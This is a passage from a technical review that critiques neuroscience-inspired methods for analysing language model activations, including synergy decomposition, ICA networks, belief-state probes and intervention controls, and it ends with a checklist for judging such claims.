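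Because M hardly differs between conditions, the index mainly ranks them by H_eff. The runs with heads removed had the same M as the repetition runs to three decimal places but scored 0.74 higher, although Ugail and Howard attribute the low score for repetition mostly to reduced metastability. Variation between runs also lowers the average H_eff. If every repetition run had an H of 0.672, H_eff would be 0.983, so the reported average of 0.891 means the runs differed considerably. This would be unsurprising if the model repeated phrases of different lengths.

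The reported tests of the differences between conditions do not match the table. In an analysis of variance, F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them. The five means and standard errors give a between-condition variance of 2.26 and a within-condition variance of 0.10, so F is about 22.6, but the paper reports 3.75. It also reports that reasoning and repetition did not differ significantly after correction (t = 2.48), but the table gives t = 7.9 for that pair. The spread of individual runs agrees closely with the standard errors in four of the five conditions, so the error is probably in the reported tests. Even so, a larger F does not justify the interpretation, because runs from the same prompt are not independent and the conditions differ in wording.

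The last column gives an idea of how much the wording can affect the score. In layers 1 and 4, the model with heads removed scored 0.25 above the intact one. Over all four recorded layers, it scored 0.24 below. Because only later layers were damaged, both differences must come from the text or from chance. They are nearly equal in size and point in opposite directions, so there is no basis for concluding that damage partly reduces organisation.

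### Synergy and redundancy

Synchrony measures whether units do the same thing at the same time. Information decomposition instead asks whether two units carry the same information or information that exists only in the combination. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, it divides their joint mutual information into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

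Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips and Y is whether they match. Either flip alone gives no information about Y, but the two together determine it, so the pair carries one bit of synergy. If X₂ is instead a copy of X₁ and Y is their shared value, each flip alone determines Y, and the bit is redundant. If the flips are independent and Y is the value of X₁, the bit is unique to X₁.

In general, three measurable quantities have to determine the four parts. These are the information from each source alone and from both together. The analyst must therefore add a rule for one part, usually redundancy. A common choice is the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The synergy then follows:

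synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to attention heads in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They gave models prompts from six categories, from correcting grammar to imagining humans living underwater, and recorded the length of each head's output vector over 100 generated tokens. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative feedforward networks that the model switches between.

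For each pair of heads, the sources were their two values at one token and the target was their two values at the next. An extended form of the decomposition divides both the sources and the target, which gives two measures. Persistent synergy is information that the two heads carry only jointly at both tokens, and persistent redundancy is information that each head carries at both tokens. The researchers averaged each measure over prompts and partner heads, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other.

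In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the middle layers had the highest synergy relative to redundancy, and the early and late layers had the lowest. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with the human brain, where redundancy dominates in sensory and motor areas and synergy dominates in areas that combine information. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. The plots do not show the size of the differences between layers, because ranking the heads and rescaling each model's layers from 0 to 1 would stretch even tiny differences to the full range.

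The researchers then switched off heads in order of their synergy ranking, which changed the next-token probabilities on text from the intact model more than switching off heads in random order did. Adding noise to the 25% most synergistic heads also lowered accuracy on competition mathematics more than adding it to random heads did, and noise in the most redundant heads did the least harm.

These results show that the selected heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random ones come from all layers. Any property that made middle layers more important for these tasks would give the same outcome. Comparing the most and least synergistic heads within each layer would separate the two explanations.

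The fine-tuning experiment has the same weakness. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half or the redundant half. The standardised difference (Hedges' g) was about 1.4 for the comparison with the random half and 5.0 for the comparison with the redundant half. With five runs per method, the 1.4 has a standard error of about 0.7, so the advantage over random heads is uncertain. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three methods did not differ significantly. They suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised training promotes memorisation, but an experiment with one small model on one subject is not enough to establish that.

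### What the measure might detect instead

Reducing a head's output to its length discards what the head writes. If a head adds a vector for singular nouns and the opposite vector for plural ones, the length of its output stays constant, so the analysis detects no information in it. Conversely, two heads that write unrelated content look redundant if both produce longer vectors at punctuation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification.

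The series are also short, which biases estimates of information upward. For 99 transitions of pure noise, the usual Gaussian estimate of the information that two heads carry about their next values averages 0.03 bits, although the true value is zero. For comparison, a head with a lag-one correlation of 0.25 carries about 0.05 bits about its own next value. Averaging over prompts does not remove the bias, because the estimates cannot be negative. Autocorrelation increases it by lowering the effective sample size. Layers with smoother head outputs could therefore get different scores even if they process information in the same way.

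A more basic problem is that the redundancy rule can produce synergy between unrelated units. Suppose two such units each hold a random bit and keep it unchanged at the next token. Each unit carries one bit about the pair's next state, and both together carry two. MMI sets the redundancy at one bit, so the formula gives one bit of synergy. It would be more natural to count each bit as unique information.

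Splitting the target as well makes this worse. Neither unit predicts the other, so MMI gives a persistent redundancy of zero. Solving for the remaining parts, some of which are negative, assigns the full two bits to persistent synergy. Heads whose outputs are steady but unrelated would therefore receive the highest synergy scores relative to redundancy. The middle-layer pattern could mean that heads there vary more independently than heads elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of integrating information. Pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt would test this, because no joint processing can link such a pair. Any layer pattern that remained would have another cause.

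Riedl and Rosas (2026) defend the approach in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Rosas also co-authored the attention-head study. They argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" to mean many different things, and that decomposition makes such claims precise enough to refute. By their definition, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They predict, for example, that reasoning models should have less synergy within each forward pass because they write intermediate results out as tokens.

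Riedl and Rosas acknowledge several limits. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources because the number of parts grows so fast, so the attention-head results cover only pairs. The theory does not determine which units, target, time step or redundancy rule to use. MMI is standard for Gaussian variables, but in other cases it may give only an upper limit on redundancy. When it does, it also gives only an upper limit on synergy, because the formula above adds redundancy to obtain synergy. A positive value is then weak evidence that any synergy exists.

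They recommend checking results under different rules, and cite a study of cooperating language model agents that used two rules. But the second rule, which is older and takes the minimum separately for each value of the target, also assigns one bit of synergy to the two unrelated units, so agreement between the two rules offers little reassurance. This problem doesn't undermine their broader argument for a shared vocabulary, but the within-layer comparison is needed to support their claim that the synergistic core is causally necessary for demanding tasks.

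### Functional networks by independent component analysis

Researchers who study fMRI often look for networks, groups of brain areas whose signals rise and fall together, using independent component analysis (ICA). The method assumes that the recorded signals X are mixtures of a few independent source signals S:

X = A S

where the matrix A shows how strongly each source appears in each recorded signal. Suppose one unit records 2a + b and another records a + 2b. PCA finds uncorrelated combinations, but many different pairs of combinations are uncorrelated. ICA also uses the fact that a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. By looking for the combinations that are furthest from a bell curve, it can recover a and b. The units with large weights for one source form a network.

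Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treated the outputs of feedforward networks as fMRI signals. They used every coordinate that these networks add to the residual stream, 9,216 in GPT-2, and called each one a neuron. Standard ICA ignores the order of the samples, so shuffling the recorded tokens would give the same functional networks. The method treats token positions as repeated observations and does not measure how activity develops along the text.

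Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts combined, then ran ICA separately on further texts and counted the networks that resembled a template. Two networks matched if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in either. For example, two networks of 30 neurons each would need to share at least 11. Across news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5-3B had 648 and ChatGLM3-6B had 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with ChatGLM3 mostly lacking such networks.

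In the masking experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for each task and then set the outputs of chosen neurons to zero. The ten networks together contained less than 2% of the neurons.

| Task | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Sentiment | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Paraphrases | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

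Masking one network of 15 neurons lowered accuracy on news topics to 67.5%, while masking another network of the same size left it at 84.8%. ICA found neurons that matter far more than average. But the few coordinates with extremely large values would probably dominate any decomposition and greatly reduce performance when masked. Liu and colleagues compared their networks only with random neurons. Masking an equal number of the highest-variance neurons would show whether grouping neurons into networks adds anything beyond selecting them by variance.

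In Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, masking ten networks reduced accuracy on most tasks to nearly zero. One of these tasks was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and always giving the same answer would score well above zero on it. The models had evidently stopped producing usable answers, so these results don't link a network to a particular function.

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the neurons in the networks and masking all others. Performance approached that of the intact model as they increased the number of components. For news topics in GPT-2, keeping 1,606 neurons (17%) gave 86.1%. Some of the other successes are less informative. On the grammar task, both larger models scored exactly 69.13% in every test with at least 64 components, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every sentence.

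In a follow-up, *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used the networks to detect whether one model derives from another. They extracted 64 networks from each model and averaged the activity in each network at every token. They correlated these series between models given the same text, and kept the highest average correlation. It was 0.95 between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and between 0.50 and 0.97 for models with half of their parameters removed. For two models with the same architecture but separate training, it was only 0.30 and 0.21. Fine-tuning therefore preserves much of how a model's activity varies over a text. Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret, because different tokenizers misalign the two series unless the analyst uses one value per word.

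Unlike these studies, *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared the networks with the brain, using fMRI recordings of 59 people listening to a story. Its method found 64 typical time courses among the neurons of BERT and three Llama models, and described each neuron with only a few of them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues aligned the words with the recording, allowed for the delayed blood response, and used the time courses to reconstruct activity throughout the brain. Many of the resulting maps overlapped with known brain networks, including those for language and attention.

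Here the activations have real times, so the analogy with fMRI is more literal. But the delayed blood response smooths every time course, and smooth series often correlate by chance. Testing across 59 people does not protect against this, because they all heard the same story. If one slow time course happened to match the listeners' shared response to the story, the match would appear in most of them. Repeating the analysis with time courses from a different story would show how many of the overlaps arise by chance.

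## Testing the methods on known systems and by intervention

Several of the measures in the previous section gave sizeable values even for unrelated series. An analyst can find such faults by running a method on a system whose workings are known and checking the result against them. When the workings are unknown, the analyst can change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

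### A microprocessor with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every step while the chip started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

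In the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. Each of those 186 only helps to perform a simple operation, such as adding two digits, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

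To compute the spectra, they averaged the switching activity within regions of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many cells. Power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, and different regions had different rhythms. Both patterns were by-products of the program the chip was running, although neuroscientists often take a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality and differing rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate.

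The connectivity analysis used Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past to another's improves the prediction of the second signal. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and for Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

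Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Some components matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real but explain little about how the chip processes information. The matches are also the best of 150 comparisons, and the researchers chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results.

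None of the methods recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also argue for methods that look for hierarchical structure and for better theories, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

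One objection is that a brain may not be a computer, so a method that fails on a chip might still work on a brain. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post on the study, raises this possibility, but as a further problem for large brain projects rather than a defence of their methods. The objection is weaker for language models, which are certainly computations.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that trained networks are a better test bed for these tools than a microprocessor because they are more like brains. Both have many units that combine weighted inputs in parallel, and nobody designs the individual connections by hand. Lindsay also warns that knowing the answer beforehand can bias the analyst towards it. To counter this, Lindsay proposes using each analysis to form a hypothesis about the network,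 then testing that hypothesis with a new experiment.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) respond to the lesion results in particular. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders and disabled its parts one at a time. Removing one neuron and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single removal. They then removed many combinations of parts and computed each part's average contribution, known as its Shapley value. By this measure, the same neuron was the most important in the network.

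Lesioning one part at a time can therefore mislead even in a tiny network, because other parts may compensate for the loss or make it worse. Shapley values account for these interactions, but they average over networks with most parts missing. In a language model, many of those networks would produce nonsense, so the average might not reflect a part's role in the intact model.

### The correct trajectory for a hidden process

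A small transformer trained on artificial data is a compromise between a chip and a language model. The experimenter knows the process that generates the data, but training determines how the network predicts it. The usual choice is a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. A predictor sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities are called the belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating it after token x:

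η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss there is a 10% chance that the person switches coins. Let b be the probability that the next toss uses coin A. It starts at 0.50, rises to 0.74 after the first toss lands heads and to 0.84 after the second does too, then drops to 0.55 after the third lands tails. These values are the correct trajectory of b. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.2 + 0.6b.

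Averaged over the possible next tokens, the rule reduces to η′ = η T, where T is the sum of the matrices T(x). For the coins, b moves 20% of the way back towards 0.5 per token on average. The autocorrelation of b is 0.8 to the power of the lag, which gives a timescale of five tokens. DMD would give an eigenvalue of 0.8, and the spectrum would slope downwards without a peak. All three methods recover how often the coins change, but not how heads or tails changes the belief. An analyst could find that by fitting a switching model with a separate rule for each token. Linear rules might come close, since only the division in the update rule is nonlinear.

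Even a correct timescale would be weak evidence that a network tracks these probabilities, because a running tally of heads and tails that gradually fades can have exactly the same autocorrelation.

Another process from Shai and colleagues repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Once the earlier tokens determine the position in this pattern, the belief state cycles with a period of three tokens. A spectrum or DMD would detect this rhythm, but the tokens have the same rhythm, so it would also appear in the input embeddings.

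A better test is a third process, which emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. Any two tokens are uncorrelated, so the tokens' spectrum is flat. *Fraudulent White Noise* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2019) shows that processes of almost any complexity can have a flat spectrum, so a flat spectrum is not evidence of randomness. But a unit that tracked the place in the three-token cycle would have a spectral peak at 1/3 cycles per token. If each sequence starts at a random point in the cycle, neither the input embeddings nor the position encoding could supply that peak, so the network must have computed it.

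Shai and colleagues did not compute spectra, and their ten-token sequences are too short for that. Cagnetta and Acevedo's experiment with artificial sentences tested autocorrelation in a similar way. No one seems to have tested spectra, DFA, DMD, switching models, Lyapunov exponents or information decomposition on transformers trained on known hidden processes.

### What trained transformers represent

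Researchers have mostly tested linear probes, which are regressions that predict the correct belief from the activations. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations. For a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the probe reproduced this pattern from the final layer. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe placed nearly every point at the centre of the triangle. The probe's fit also improved as the transformer trained.

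For the process with two random bits, no single layer represented the beliefs well, but all layers together did. Some of these beliefs differ even though they give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the beliefs as represented in the activations matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information to update its beliefs. A transformer can't apply the update rule from one token to the next within a layer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information from earlier positions to build the belief.

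*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) added stricter controls. It trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and six tokens, in three versions that differed in how clearly the tokens revealed the state. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the hidden state with R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but did about equally well on untrained transformers.

The study then divided the hidden states into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state of the process, and counted the transitions between clusters. It also replaced the hidden state at one position with the average for a chosen cluster and compared the network's prediction with the correct prediction for the matching process state. The table gives the errors as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which are zero when two probability distributions are identical.

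| Error (KL divergence) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition table, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition table, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition table, shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Prediction, no replacement | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Prediction, average for the correct cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Prediction, average for a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

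In the easy version, the untrained network did nearly as well as the trained one, probably because its hidden state still contains the latest token, which usually reveals the state. Comparing the trained network only with shuffled states would have made the transition table look learned. Only the medium version shows a clear benefit of training.

Abdullah X attributes the failure in the hard version to the tokens revealing too little about the hidden state, but the networks may not have learned the process. Training stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats of the best possible. Based on the published probabilities, predicting from the exact hidden state would lower the loss by only about 0.019 nats compared with predicting from token frequencies alone. A network that had learned only those frequencies would therefore have met the stopping criterion.

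In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models 20,000 letters each, generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes that the models had not been trained on. Late in the sequence, linear probes at the best layer recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

The processes change slowly, so most test positions had training positions nearby with similar beliefs, which could have helped these probes. Using separate blocks for training and testing barely changed the results for three of the four families of processes. In the fourth, some results fell substantially, in one case from 0.88 to 0.64. The advantage over simpler explanations is also smaller than the high values suggest, because in most families beliefs were still surprisingly easy to decode when each letter depended only on the one before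 it.

### Designing an intervention

An intervention should change the part of the activations that contains the pattern and leave the rest alone. If the pattern is in the projection onto a direction w, the analyst changes the hidden state at each token t to

h(t) + a(t) w

where a(t) is the size of the change. To remove the pattern, the analyst chooses a(t) so that the projection always equals its average over other texts. To replace it, the analyst chooses a(t) so that the projection follows a different series, such as the one from another text or the same rhythm shifted by half a cycle. The change has to be in the language model itself. The state-swap test for reasoning regimes altered only the fitted model.

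The first control applies the same a(t) to another direction at the same layer. Simply removing a random direction is an unfair comparison because the change may be much smaller. If the projection onto w has a standard deviation of 5 and the projection onto the random direction has a standard deviation of 1, removing the random direction makes a change only a fifth as large. Hidden states should also normally vary about as much along the control direction as they do along w. The experiments on transplanted regimes and synergistic heads both lacked such a control.

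The second control keeps the direction w but scrambles the timing of a(t), for example by phase randomisation. If the effect is the same as with the original a(t), the direction matters but the timing may not.

When the pattern is a frequency band, the analyst should estimate it from earlier tokens only. A filter applied to the whole text also uses later tokens, so subtracting its output could reveal the next token to the model and improve its predictions for the wrong reason.

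Before running the experiment, the analyst should write down which of the network's predictions will change, in which direction and by how much. For the line attractor in sentiment networks, a move along the curve should change the final rating, while a move of the same size off the curve should fade. When the process is known, the analyst can predict exact probabilities. In the coin example, the network should give heads a probability of 0.70 after two heads. Replacing its belief with the one that follows two tails should lower that probability to 0.30.

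*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained transformers on data from interacting agents, replaced the representation of one part of the belief at a time, and compared the network's predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for the altered combination. The comparisons included the unedited network, a change that should have no effect, and an unrelated sequence.

Balcells and colleagues replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the predictions moved to those implied by the new belief, with an error close to that of the unedited model. Inserting random beliefs did not move the predictions to the same target, so the content of the edit matters. However, a belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, and the effect might come only from the part of the belief that does this. They leave open whether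 the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

### Activations the model never produces

An edited hidden state may be unlike any the model produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen even when every coordinate comes from a natural state. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also found unnatural states after three common kinds of intervention on real networks.

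Such a state is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one, but not if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. The model may then behave as the analyst predicted, but for a different reason, so a successful prediction does not rule out this problem.

One check is to measure how far the edited state is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between coordinates. By default, it flags distances above 2. This threshold suits a single projection, but for normally distributed data the average squared distance equals the number of coordinates, so an ordinary hidden state with 4,096 coordinates would have a distance of about 64 and be flagged. For whole hidden states, a threshold that only 1% of unedited states exceed is safer.

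The analyst can also insert a complete hidden state from another text. Abdullah X did this and found that, in the easy and medium versions, a state from a different cluster changed the predictions much more than one from the same cluster. Each inserted state is natural by itself but may not fit its new context.

### Copies in the stored context

Editing one position does not remove the information from the rest of the context. In the coin example, suppose the analyst replaces the belief after two heads with the belief after two tails, and the next toss is heads. The network should then give heads a probability of 0.47 if it updates the edited belief, or 0.72 if it recomputes the belief from the original tokens. An edit can therefore change the next prediction as expected but have no effect on the one after it.

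Later layers can also undo an edit at the same position. When Balcells and colleagues changed beliefs in early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction. A weak effect is therefore not good evidence that a pattern is unimportant. The analyst can edit more positions or layers, including the cached keys and values, but larger edits are more likely to damage the model.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a task that tests whether an edit carries forward to later steps. A model follows a series of moves and reports its position after each one. Each state has a visible part and a hidden bit. The analyst changes only the hidden bit, and the task's rules determine the correct result of the next move. If the edit only pushed the model's output towards a new answer, the model would not continue correctly.

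### General damage and specific effects

Removing almost anything important makes a language model worse at most tasks, so the analyst should choose a control task of similar difficulty that does not need the removed pattern, and predict that performance on it will stay the same. Suppose that removing a slow direction lowers accuracy on questions about earlier paragraphs from 80% to 50%. If accuracy on single-sentence questions also falls by 30 points, the model has probably become worse overall rather than specifically losing its memory of earlier text.

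An intervention can also reduce prediction error by almost the same amount regardless of which state the analyst inserts. In the hard version of the four-state process, inserting the average for the correct cluster reduced the error by 43%, and inserting the average for a wrong cluster reduced it by 42%.

### A checklist for judging a claim

The questions below go from the weakest evidence to the strongest. A paper can pass a later question without passing an earlier one. For example, if intervening on a direction changes behaviour but the rhythm is no stronger than in suitable surrogates, the direction matters but the claim about rhythm remains unsupported.

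1. Is there a visible pattern? The paper should show it across many independent texts, not only in selected examples, and report how many layers, units and settings the researchers tried. Its measure should also match its name, so that a "Lyapunov exponent", for instance, comes from pairs of nearby trajectories.

2. Does the pattern go beyond surrogates? It should be stronger than in artificial series with the same autocorrelation, in an untrained model, and in the input embeddings. The method should also find the pattern in a known system that has it, and not in one that lacks it.

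3. Does it predict anything on unseen text? The researchers should fix the layer, directions and thresholds before testing on new texts, preferably from different prompts or sources. The predictions should beat simple baselines, such as assuming no change, counting tokens or using only the last few tokens.

4. Does changing the pattern have a specific effect? The researchers should predict the direction and size of the effect beforehand. It should exceed the effects of equally large changes in matched directions and of changes with scrambled timing, while leaving unrelated abilities intact. The edited states should resemble natural ones, and if the claim is that the model carries information forward, the effect should continue at later tokens.
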